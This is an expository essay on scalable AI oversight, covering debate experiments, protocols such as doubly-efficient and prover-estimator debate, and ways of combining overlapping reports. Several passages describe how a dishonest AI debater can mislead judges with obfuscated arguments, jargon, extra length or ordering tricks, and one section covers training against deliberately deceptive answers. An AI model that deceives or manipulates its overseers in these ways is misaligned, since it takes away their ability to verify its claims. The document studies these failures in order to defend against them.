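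Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started below chance, which left it more room to improve. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 judges, too few to establish that 57.6% is better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

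AI judges with no planted beliefs started from a much higher level, and the debates moved them in both directions:

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. The title's contrast between people and AI models is therefore too simple. The people knew little about the topics, so a debate could teach them a lot. Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, and a skilled debater arguing for the wrong one could easily mislead them.

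An overseer may also have an opinion about the system. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told people that a model was right most of the time, which is closer to ordinary use than a consultant who is wrong half the time. In one study, 192 people talked to GPT-4 about hard questions that it answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

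Deferring to such a model can be reasonable. If it is right 75% of the time and the overseer has no other information, she should switch to the other answer only on evidence at least three times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. If an argument is only twice as likely when the model is wrong, there is still a 60% chance that the model is right. Like the overseer's weak signal about the patch, the argument is informative but doesn't change her decision. To beat simple deference, a protocol has to produce evidence strong enough to pass the threefold threshold.

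Debaters can also exploit biases in how people judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote AI debates about four detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an order meant to make early information stick. Among 369 participants, these techniques moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant alone.

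Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so a randomly chosen manipulation might have less effect. The longer speeches also contained an additional reason, which a judge could reasonably give some weight. Only one side used the techniques at a time, whereas training would teach them to both. Their effects might then partly cancel, though the debate could still become less informative.

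Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favored longer arguments and answers in certain positions, and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. Word limits and judging each debate in both orders reduced some of these effects. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that an AI judge favored whichever debater spoke second when the debaters took turns, so it is safer to have them write at the same time. Debaters were also more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which would help the judge find the right answer only if those beliefs were true.

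### When more information does harm

By Blackwell's theorem, a judge who updates by Bayes' rule is never worse off, on average, with a more informative signal. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks whether this guarantee holds for any other updating rule, and uses two simple examples to show how the guarantee can fail.

Suppose half the patches are sound. Approving a sound patch earns 20, approving a flawed one loses 30, and rejecting any patch earns 0, so approving a patch is better than rejecting it only if it is more than 60% likely to be sound.

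The first case is an overseer who overreacts to a good signal. A bad signal proves that the patch is flawed, and a good one should raise her probability that it is sound to 9/16, or about 56%. She should reject the patch either way and earn 0. If a good signal instead raises her probability to 62.5%, she approves. Good signals arrive 8/9 of the time, and each approval loses 1.875 on average, so having the signal lowers her expected payoff from 0 to about −1.67.

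Now take one who underreacts, moving only half as far from 50% as Bayes' rule requires. She can have either of two signals:

| Signal | Bayesian posterior | Probability of this result | Her belief | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0 | 1/3 | 25% | Reject |
| Coarse | 75% | 2/3 | 62.5% | Approve |
| Fine | 0 | 1/3 | 25% | Reject |
| Fine | 62.5% | 1/3 | 56.25% | Reject (a mistake) |
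| Fine | 87.5% | 1/3 | 68.75% | Approve |

The coarse signal is a garbling of the fine one because it merges the two upper results. She earns 5 on average with the coarse signal but 4.58 with the fine one. A Bayesian would average 5 with either.

Overreacting to information is a more serious mistake than underreacting. An overseer who underreacts may miss opportunities, but she never does worse than she would with no information. One who overreacts can lose an unlimited amount if the stakes are high enough. Whitmeyer proves that, among updating rules that always distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and every real improvement in a signal helps in some decision. With three or more states, the only continuous rules of this kind under which more information never hurts are Bayes' rule and never changing one's mind.

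This suggests a reason why debate works better with hidden stories, although Whitmeyer doesn't discuss debate. If a judge starts at 50–50 and has to pick the likelier of two answers, overreacting or underreacting to an argument doesn't change the choice, because the judge's belief still moves to the correct side of 50%. Overreacting can change the choice of a judge with prior knowledge. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of the right answer and hears an argument that should lower this to 67%. If the judge overreacts and drops to 33%, they switch to the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were overconfident after debates, while people were underconfident. Overreaction could explain some of the losses among AI judges who already knew the answers, but no experiment here measured it directly.

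If a judge distorts beliefs in a regular way, others can correct for it. The underreacting overseer's belief of 56.25% is halfway between 50% and the Bayesian posterior of 62.5%, so anyone who knows her habit can recover the posterior and approve the patch. Learning the habit requires past cases with known answers. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of jargon or length, which can lead a judge to different verdicts in two debates with the same evidence.

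## Debates that break a question into checkable parts

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information, while an engineer who has all 50,000 lines of a program but can't work out whether a change to it is safe lacks time and skill. Blackwell's theorem doesn't measure the engineer's shortfall, because it assumes unlimited reasoning.

Debate was less reliable in experiments where nothing was hidden from the judge. The protocols in this section steer a debate toward one small step that the judge can check. The results are mostly theorems, so they depend heavily on assumptions about the debaters and the judge.

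### One path through a large argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate in which two debaters (usually called Alice and Bob) take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. If Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation, Bob might reply that Bali is warmer. Alice could then object that a passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob could answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters choose well, the path leads to a point that the judge can settle.

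Counting primes shows how much work this can save. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split her total, so she claims there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The judge checks only that these add up to 26. Bob knows there are 10 in the upper half, so he disputes that count, and Alice has to split it. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, such as "91 is prime", and the judge can see that $91=7\times13$. For primes up to $2^{60}$, 60 splits are enough.

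Irving and colleagues describe the power of such games by replacing the judge with an efficient algorithm $H$, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Longer games allow the same judge to settle harder questions:

| Procedure | The answer to $q$ is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | $H(q)$ | P |
| One system offers a justification $x$ | $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ | NP |
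| Alice offers $x$ and Bob replies with $y$ | $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Alice and Bob take many turns | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

The proposal is closely related to *interactive proofs*, in which an efficient verifier questions one powerful and untrusted prover. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover is enough for all of PSPACE. But that result requires a mathematically precise test of correctness, and nobody can write one down for human judgment. Developers can only ask people questions and record the answers, which makes human judgment a *black box*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's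 theorem fails in general when the test involves a black box, but competition between two debaters can make up for this.

Debate also depends on whether people can act as judges. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to a single inference about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors". A judge who knows basic logic could check the inference without knowing what either term means. They expected readers to be uneasy about this, which is reasonable because such a judge might miss a subtle error.

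### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could work this out. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false answer with a few flawed steps that neither side could locate. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way.

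Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest Alice can claim that it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

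Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because a search for factors looks so different from an honest argument. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones also branched into dozens of claims, many of which could undermine the conclusion if they were wrong. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it contains a mistake somewhere.

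Random checks don't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and, if it is flawed at all, exactly one of them is wrong. An overseer who checks 100 random steps will miss the flaw 90% of the time. If she started at 50–50 and found no mistake, she should be only about 53% confident that the argument is correct.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. They also believed that many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind. An expert can be justifiably confident because of long experience but still unable to lay out the reasons in steps a layperson could check.

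### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, works for arguments small enough to write out. Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Bob can find a mistake by going through the argument in order, so he doesn't need unlimited computing power. For a computation of $T$ steps, the honest side's work grows roughly as $T\log T$, however powerful the dishonest side is, and the number of human judgments stays fixed.

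The judge hardly has to read anything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must read when Alice writes out a calculation made of $m$ elementary operations on bits. Bob's objection gives the address of one operation, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits. The judge then reads Alice's value for that operation and the values of its two inputs, for a total of

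$$\log_2 m+3.$$

For about a million operations, that is 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgments on which human raters disagree. In their example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she expects three quarters of raters to call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument. It grows as $K^2$, where $K$ limits how much small errors in the predicted judgments can change the final answer. But even for $K=1$, the constants in the protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A sharper analysis could probably lower this figure a lot.

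Alice has the greater burden. For a change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in terms an AI system can judge can be far too long to produce in terms a person can judge. Alice would then have to expand only the disputed parts, which brings back the obfuscated arguments.

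### Probabilities in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges it.

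Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which have to be true. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the claim as a whole is certainly false. If Alice says that 0.9 is too low for some subclaim and the judge settles it, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is

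$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

She could profit only by knowing where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

But Bob could give the same probabilities when all ten subclaims are true. Alice could then show only that he was off by 0.1 on each, although he was completely wrong about the main claim. The protocol therefore works well only for *stable* arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, however the errors are related. When ten subclaims all have to be true, $\rho$ is 10, because the errors might never overlap. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, for example, one of the ten could always be wrong.

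If Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable enough, she can reliably earn a reward by being honest. If she can't find such an argument, she loses even when her conclusion is true, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Developers can also tell whether training has worked from Alice's average reward, without knowing the correct answers.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so some individual verdicts may be wrong. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof shows that a good one exists without giving a practical way to find it. The bound on his computation also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about $10^{89}$ for 99.

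### Arguments too sensitive to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, in which case she loses, or picks one subclaim at random to debate further.

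Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a topic are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have a probability of at least $17/66$, or slightly more than 1/4, of choosing one she is wrong about.

If Alice says that 50 papers support her, a single bad paper is enough to overturn the majority. Checking one paper at random might find it only 2% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol instead lets him reject her argument as too sensitive to a single error.

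| Papers Alice says support her, out of 99 | Fewest that must be bad if her claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a bad one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | at least 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | at least 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | at least 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which extends this reasoning to any rule for combining subclaims. Call a set $B$ of subclaims *critical* if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would change her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge0$ so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

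$$\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge1\ \text{for every critical set }B.$$

When Alice claims 66 supporting papers, every critical set contains at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of $66/17\approx3.9$. He then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a critical set, so with a sensitivity of at most $\rho$, he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The method doesn't test whether a majority of papers should settle the question, which is doubtful if many of them rely on the same data.

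A person may not be able to judge a whole paper either, so Alice may have to split each subclaim again. If the argument has $d$ levels, a debate about a lie at the top reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. Bob needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to catch the lie, while checking every branch would mean judging $99^d$ final claims.

| Levels $d$ | $4^d$ | $99^d$ |
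|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 9.5 billion |

With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, an overseer needs 191 debates, each ending in one human judgment, for a 95% chance of catching a lie. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one judgment, but Alice would have to write out nearly a million final claims.

The new protocol's guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for every question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater no matter what the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

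### Human judgment as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments one at a time. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the final questions are all different, any method that errs with probability at most $\epsilon$ needs at least

$$(1-2\epsilon)\,\rho^d$$

judgments. For three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and a 5% error rate, that is 58. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole tree of claims.

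The proof compares two worlds in which people would answer a small set of the final questions differently, and those differences reverse the conclusion. For any method the checker uses to select questions, there is such a set that it rarely asks about. Until the checker asks a question from that set, everything it sees is the same in both worlds.

To beat this limit, a protocol would have to use something besides separate answers from people. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob's ability to solve the subproblems might help. Another possibility is to use the internal steps that produce each judgment, as the classical theorems on interactive proofs do with computations, but they consider this implausible for human judgment because it would be like reading the code behind it. A weaker structure may be enough in some cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs single-prover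 protocols for computations that still give the right result when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong, or for judgments that follow a simple algebraic formula. People's judgments surely have some regularity, since someone who rejects one study for lacking a control group will probably reject others for the same reason. Nobody has yet used such regularity to build a better debate protocol.

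### Judges who make mistakes

These theorems mostly treat human judgments as correct by definition. Suppose instead that judges get 1% of the final claims wrong. In the example with 191 debates, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied. The overseer would have to look at how often she loses, which would be 1% of the time if she is honest and at least 2.5% if she is lying. With more levels, the difference would soon be too small to detect.

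*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes such mistakes in its model. A person questions one AI system about a claim, with no second debater. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system answers, so a persuasive explanation doesn't count as evidence.

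For example, suppose an AI system claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. The person can draw a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes much less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If the claim is false, the two results differ at least half the time. If the person makes a mistake in 1% of checks, a false claim passes all five of five checks with probability at most $0.51^5$, or about 3.5%, and a true claim does so with probability at least $0.99^5$, or about 95%. With ten checks, the limit for a false claim falls to about 0.1%, but the minimum for a true claim also falls, to about 90%.

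Other claims are harder to check in pieces. If a conference schedule has 20 requirements and violates only one, checking one at random finds the violation 5% of the time. The organizer would need 59 such checks to be 95% sure of finding it, so checking all 20 would be easier. Zhang and colleagues work out when small checks are more reliable than one large check with the same total effort, but they don't measure how often people make mistakes. Their simulations used a second AI model in place of the person. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

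### Proofs that a machine can check

One false step can ruin a mathematical proof, so checking random steps of a long proof is nearly useless. But if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, and the obfuscated-arguments problem disappears. The overseer then needs no debate and very little trust in the system that found the proof.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the formal proof has 17.4 million lines. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 24 working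 years.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to put an earlier 166-page proof by OpenAI into a form that a machine can check. This assumes 40 hours a page for an undergraduate textbook and 20 times as much for research. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

Readers missed a flaw in an early version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate, which relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project corrected the definition. The theorem on doubly-efficient debate with varying judgments has a Lean proof.

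The overseer still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem she cares about, because, as Leech and colleagues point out, a certificate doesn't show that it does. Experts can make this comparison for a famous conjecture, but for a patch, somebody would first have to state formally what the patch should do, and a proof can't expose a requirement missing from that specification.

A certificate also conveys very little of what the system has worked out. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticized and generalized its proof, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs will overwhelm the limited attention available for this. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is much more positive about the results but also wants to keep human understanding central. He expects mathematicians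 who understood the new ideas to find many further uses for them. An overseer can do without that understanding if they only need to know whether a statement is true, but they may need it to decide what to do next.

Most questions about AI systems mix claims that a machine can check with claims that only people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. For a patch, Alice might prove that a function always returns a sorted list, and then debate Bob on whether it is fast enough for users.

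## Combining reports whose evidence overlaps

An overseer who mixes methods in this way has several kinds of evidence about the same patch, such as a proof, the verdict of a debate and a few reviewers' opinions. Even if every source is honest, unlike the rival advisers with their own aims, what the sources show together depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

### Two checkers who agree

Take the original patch, which is sound with probability 0.5, and the model whose signal about it is right 90% of the time. Two checkers are each right 70% of the time, and both say "sound". The probability that they are right depends on where their reports came from:

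- If the second checker copied the first, the second report adds nothing, and the probability is 0.70.
- If each checker saw the model's signal through separate noise that flips it 25% of the time, both report "sound" with probability $0.75^2=0.5625$ after a good signal and $0.25^2=0.0625$ after a bad one. The model's signal was therefore good with probability 0.9, and the patch is sound with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$.
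- If each checker ran a separate test, with errors that are independent in each state, the probability is $0.49/(0.49+0.09)\approx0.845$.

When approving a flawed patch loses 4, the overseer should approve only if the probability that the patch is sound is above 0.8. If she assumes the checkers' errors are independent but the checkers are copies of each other, she approves half of all patches and loses 0.25 per patch on average, whereas rejecting every patch would lose nothing.

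The gap widens as more checkers agree:

| Checkers who all say "sound" | Copies | Separately noisy views of the model's signal | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.871 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.897 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.70 | just under 0.9 | 0.9998 |

The third column approaches the model's own 90% but can't pass it. However many checkers there are, their reports together are a garbling of the model's signal, so the overseer's posterior is always a weighted average of the model's two possible posteriors, 0.9 and 0.1. Because the noise differs from checker to checker, pooling many reports can bring her close to 90%, which is impossible with one noisy report. If the checkers all read the same summary of the model's work, she can learn at most what the summary contains by pooling their reports.

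She can't reliably identify the right column from how often the checkers agree. Copies always agree, checkers with separately noisy views agree on 62.5% of patches, and checkers with independent errors agree on 58%. Telling the last two apart would take several hundred patches. Even an exact agreement rate isn't enough, because errors can overlap more on flawed patches than on sound ones, or the reverse. Suppose the checkers are never both wrong on sound patches but are both wrong on 22.5% of flawed ones. They still agree 62.5% of the time overall, but the probability that a patch is sound after two "sound" verdicts is only $0.4/(0.4+0.225)=0.64$, which is lower than after one verdict. If they were instead never both wrong on flawed patches but both wrong on 22.5% of sound ones, the agreement rate would be the same, but two "sound" verdicts would be conclusive.

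### Acting when the overlap is unknown

De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study a decision maker who understands each source on its own but doesn't know how the sources are correlated. They look for the decision rule with the highest expected payoff under the correlation least favorable to that rule. With two states and two actions, that rule is to use only the best source.

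Their example concerns two symptoms and a treatment, but the numbers also work for patches. A lenient test passes 90% of sound patches and 50% of flawed ones. A strict test passes 50% of sound patches and 10% of flawed ones. Approving a sound patch earns 3 and approving a flawed one loses 2. The overseer averages 0.85 if she follows the lenient test and 0.65 if she follows the strict one. No way of combining the two tests guarantees more than 0.85.

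The proof uses the *Blackwell supremum*, the least informative signal that ranks at least as high as every source in the Blackwell order. Someone with all the sources can ignore all but one, so the combination ranks at least as high as each source, and therefore at least as high as the supremum. With two states, the supremum always exists, and some correlation makes the combination exactly as informative as the supremum, so that correlation is the worst case for every decision.

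In a two-action decision, a rule's expected payoff depends only on how often it approves sound patches and how often it approves flawed ones. The lenient test gives the pair $(0.9, 0.5)$ for these two rates, and the strict test gives $(0.5, 0.1)$. With the supremum, the overseer can achieve only the pairs achievable with one source and mixtures of those pairs. The expected payoff is linear in the pair, so no mixture does better than the best pair in it, and the overseer can achieve that pair with one source.

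With more actions, a second source can be useful. Suppose the overseer can hold the patch for a payoff of 0, release it to a few users, or release it to everyone:

| | Hold | Limited release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound patch | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Flawed patch | 0 | −2 | −5 |

She can guarantee 1.0 with either test alone. With both, she can guarantee 1.2 by choosing full release if both pass, limited release if only one does, and holding the patch if neither does. This works because the decision splits into two steps. Going from holding to limited release gains 3 or loses 2, and the lenient test is better for that step. Going from limited to full release gains 2 or loses 3, and the strict test is better for that one. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two states she never needs more sources than the number of actions minus one, however many are available. A source that does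 fairly well at every step can be useless to her if at each step some other source does better.

With three or more states, the Blackwell supremum may not exist, and two sources can help even with a yes-or-no question. For example, one of Wang's two reviewers learns only whether a patch is sound, and the other learns only whether it is insecure. Neither alone helps decide whether the patch is slow, but their reports together always settle it. De Oliveira and colleagues show that the best guarantee still comes from splitting the decision into parts and giving each part to the source that is best at it.

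Under the theorem's rule, the overseer rejects the patch even when both 70% checkers say "sound". Neither checker's report is worth anything alone at those payoffs, so no rule for combining them guarantees more than 0. If their errors were independent, rejecting the patch in that case would lower the overseer's expected payoff by 0.065 per patch. The worst case is probably too pessimistic for someone who knows a little about how her sources work. But in this case, the whole value of the second opinion comes from what she assumes about its overlap with the first.

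### When agreement implies accuracy

An overseer and a model can also exchange estimates repeatedly. Robert Aumann proved in his agreement theorem (1976) that if two people start with the same prior, reason by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes how such people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their current estimates. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the amount of communication they need depends only on how closely they want to agree, regardless of how much each of them knows.

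If an overseer has no evidence the model lacks, she can only adopt the estimate it honestly reports. When the model reports 0.9, she moves to 0.9, and nothing she could say would change the model's estimate, so their agreement is no check on the model. If she has run a separate test and the patch failed it, she moves to 0.79 after hearing 0.9. When she reports 0.79, the model infers her test result and moves to 0.79 as well.

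Agreement can also leave information unused. Suppose a patch changes a message format and works only if the client and the server have both switched to the new format or both kept the old one. The overseer has information only about the client's format, and the model has information only about the server's. Each considers the other side equally likely to use either format, so both assign a probability of 0.5 to the patch working. They agree immediately, and exchanging estimates again would never change them, although their combined information determines whether the patch works.

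The two signals in this example are *complements*, because each is worth more to someone who has the other. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the signals are substitutes instead. Let $Y$ be 1 for a sound patch and 0 for a flawed one, let $\sigma$ and $\tau$ be the two signals, and let $\mu$ with a subscript be the expected value of $Y$ given those signals. The basic condition is

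$$\mathbb{E}(Y-\mu_\tau)^2-\mathbb{E}(Y-\mu_{\sigma\tau})^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}(Y-\mu)^2-\mathbb{E}(Y-\mu_\sigma)^2.$$

The left side is how much $\sigma$ reduces the expected squared error for someone who already has $\tau$, and the right side is how much it does for someone who doesn't. The theorem needs the same inequality to hold whenever the two parties have partly narrowed down each other's signals. The overseer's separate test of the patch meets this condition. The test reduces the expected squared error by 0.04 on its own, but by only about 0.006 for someone who already has the model's signal.

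Under this condition, if the average squared difference between the two estimates is at most $4\epsilon$, each estimate has an average squared distance of at most $10\epsilon^{1/3}$ from the one the overseer and the model would reach by sharing everything. To see why, divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. If the two nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so the overseer learns little from hearing which interval contains the model's estimate. An outsider who knew only that interval would hardly change their estimate after learning the rest of the model's signal, because the interval is narrow. The overseer would change hers even less on average, because the signals are substitutes.

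The guarantee is loose, because the two experts would have to agree to within about 0.00006 to ensure a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate. The theorem also extends to other measures of disagreement, which matters for rare disasters. Two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 billion almost agree by squared error but are far apart by KL divergence.

An overseer who knows that the signals are substitutes can get nearly all of the model's information about a question by exchanging probabilities with it, without following its reasoning. But flaws that arise from how two parts of a program interact look more like the format example. "Accurate" here also means only close to the estimate that the overseer's and model's combined information supports. Two copies of a 70% checker agree immediately and are perfectly accurate in this sense, although they are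 wrong 30% of the time.

### Scoring reports against one another

Paying an adviser against observed outcomes requires the overseer to find out the truth eventually. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, replaces the truth with other advisers' reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a version of it to language models. One model, the *source*, gives an answer $A_s$. An *expert*, which can be a much weaker model, predicts the answer $A_t$ of another model, the *target*, both before and after seeing the source's answer. The source earns

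$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t),$$

which is how much its answer improved the prediction.

Suppose two checkers make independent errors and agree on 58% of patches. Before seeing any report, the expert gives each possible verdict from the second checker a probability of 0.5. After seeing the first checker's report, the expert gives the same verdict from the second a probability of 0.58. The first checker scores $\ln(0.58/0.5)\approx0.15$ if the second agrees and about −0.17 if not. It averages 0.013 by reporting honestly and −0.039 by reversing its answers. If everyone shares the same prior, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues prove that an approximate version still holds when priors differ, if there are many participants and experts and all their priors come from the same population.

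The score measures how well reports predict each other, so it rises as their evidence overlaps more. The average score for honesty is 0.032 when two checkers have separately noisy views of the model's signal and 0.69 when they are identical copies, although each checker is right 70% of the time in both cases.

When most checkers share an error, a checker that answers correctly can score lower than the rest. Suppose nine of ten checkers learned from the same outdated manual that a certain function is safe. When a patch uses it, they honestly say "sound", while the tenth checker knows about the problem and says "flawed". If the expert uses the same probabilities as before, the nine average about 0.11 and the tenth gets −0.17, so training on these scores would teach the tenth checker the manual's mistake. Qiu and colleagues point out that somebody who gets a tricky question right can often guess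 where others will go wrong. So although the tenth checker can't score well when it has to choose between "sound" and "flawed", it could with a written answer that mentioned the manual, if the expert understood it.

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a 135-million-parameter expert. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. In tests of whether scores could identify deceptive models, direct judges did worse than guessing when the models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at more than 100 times. However, only one of the four participants that supplied the training answers was told to deceive, so the honest answer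 was usually also the most common one. The theorems cover models that deceive independently, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

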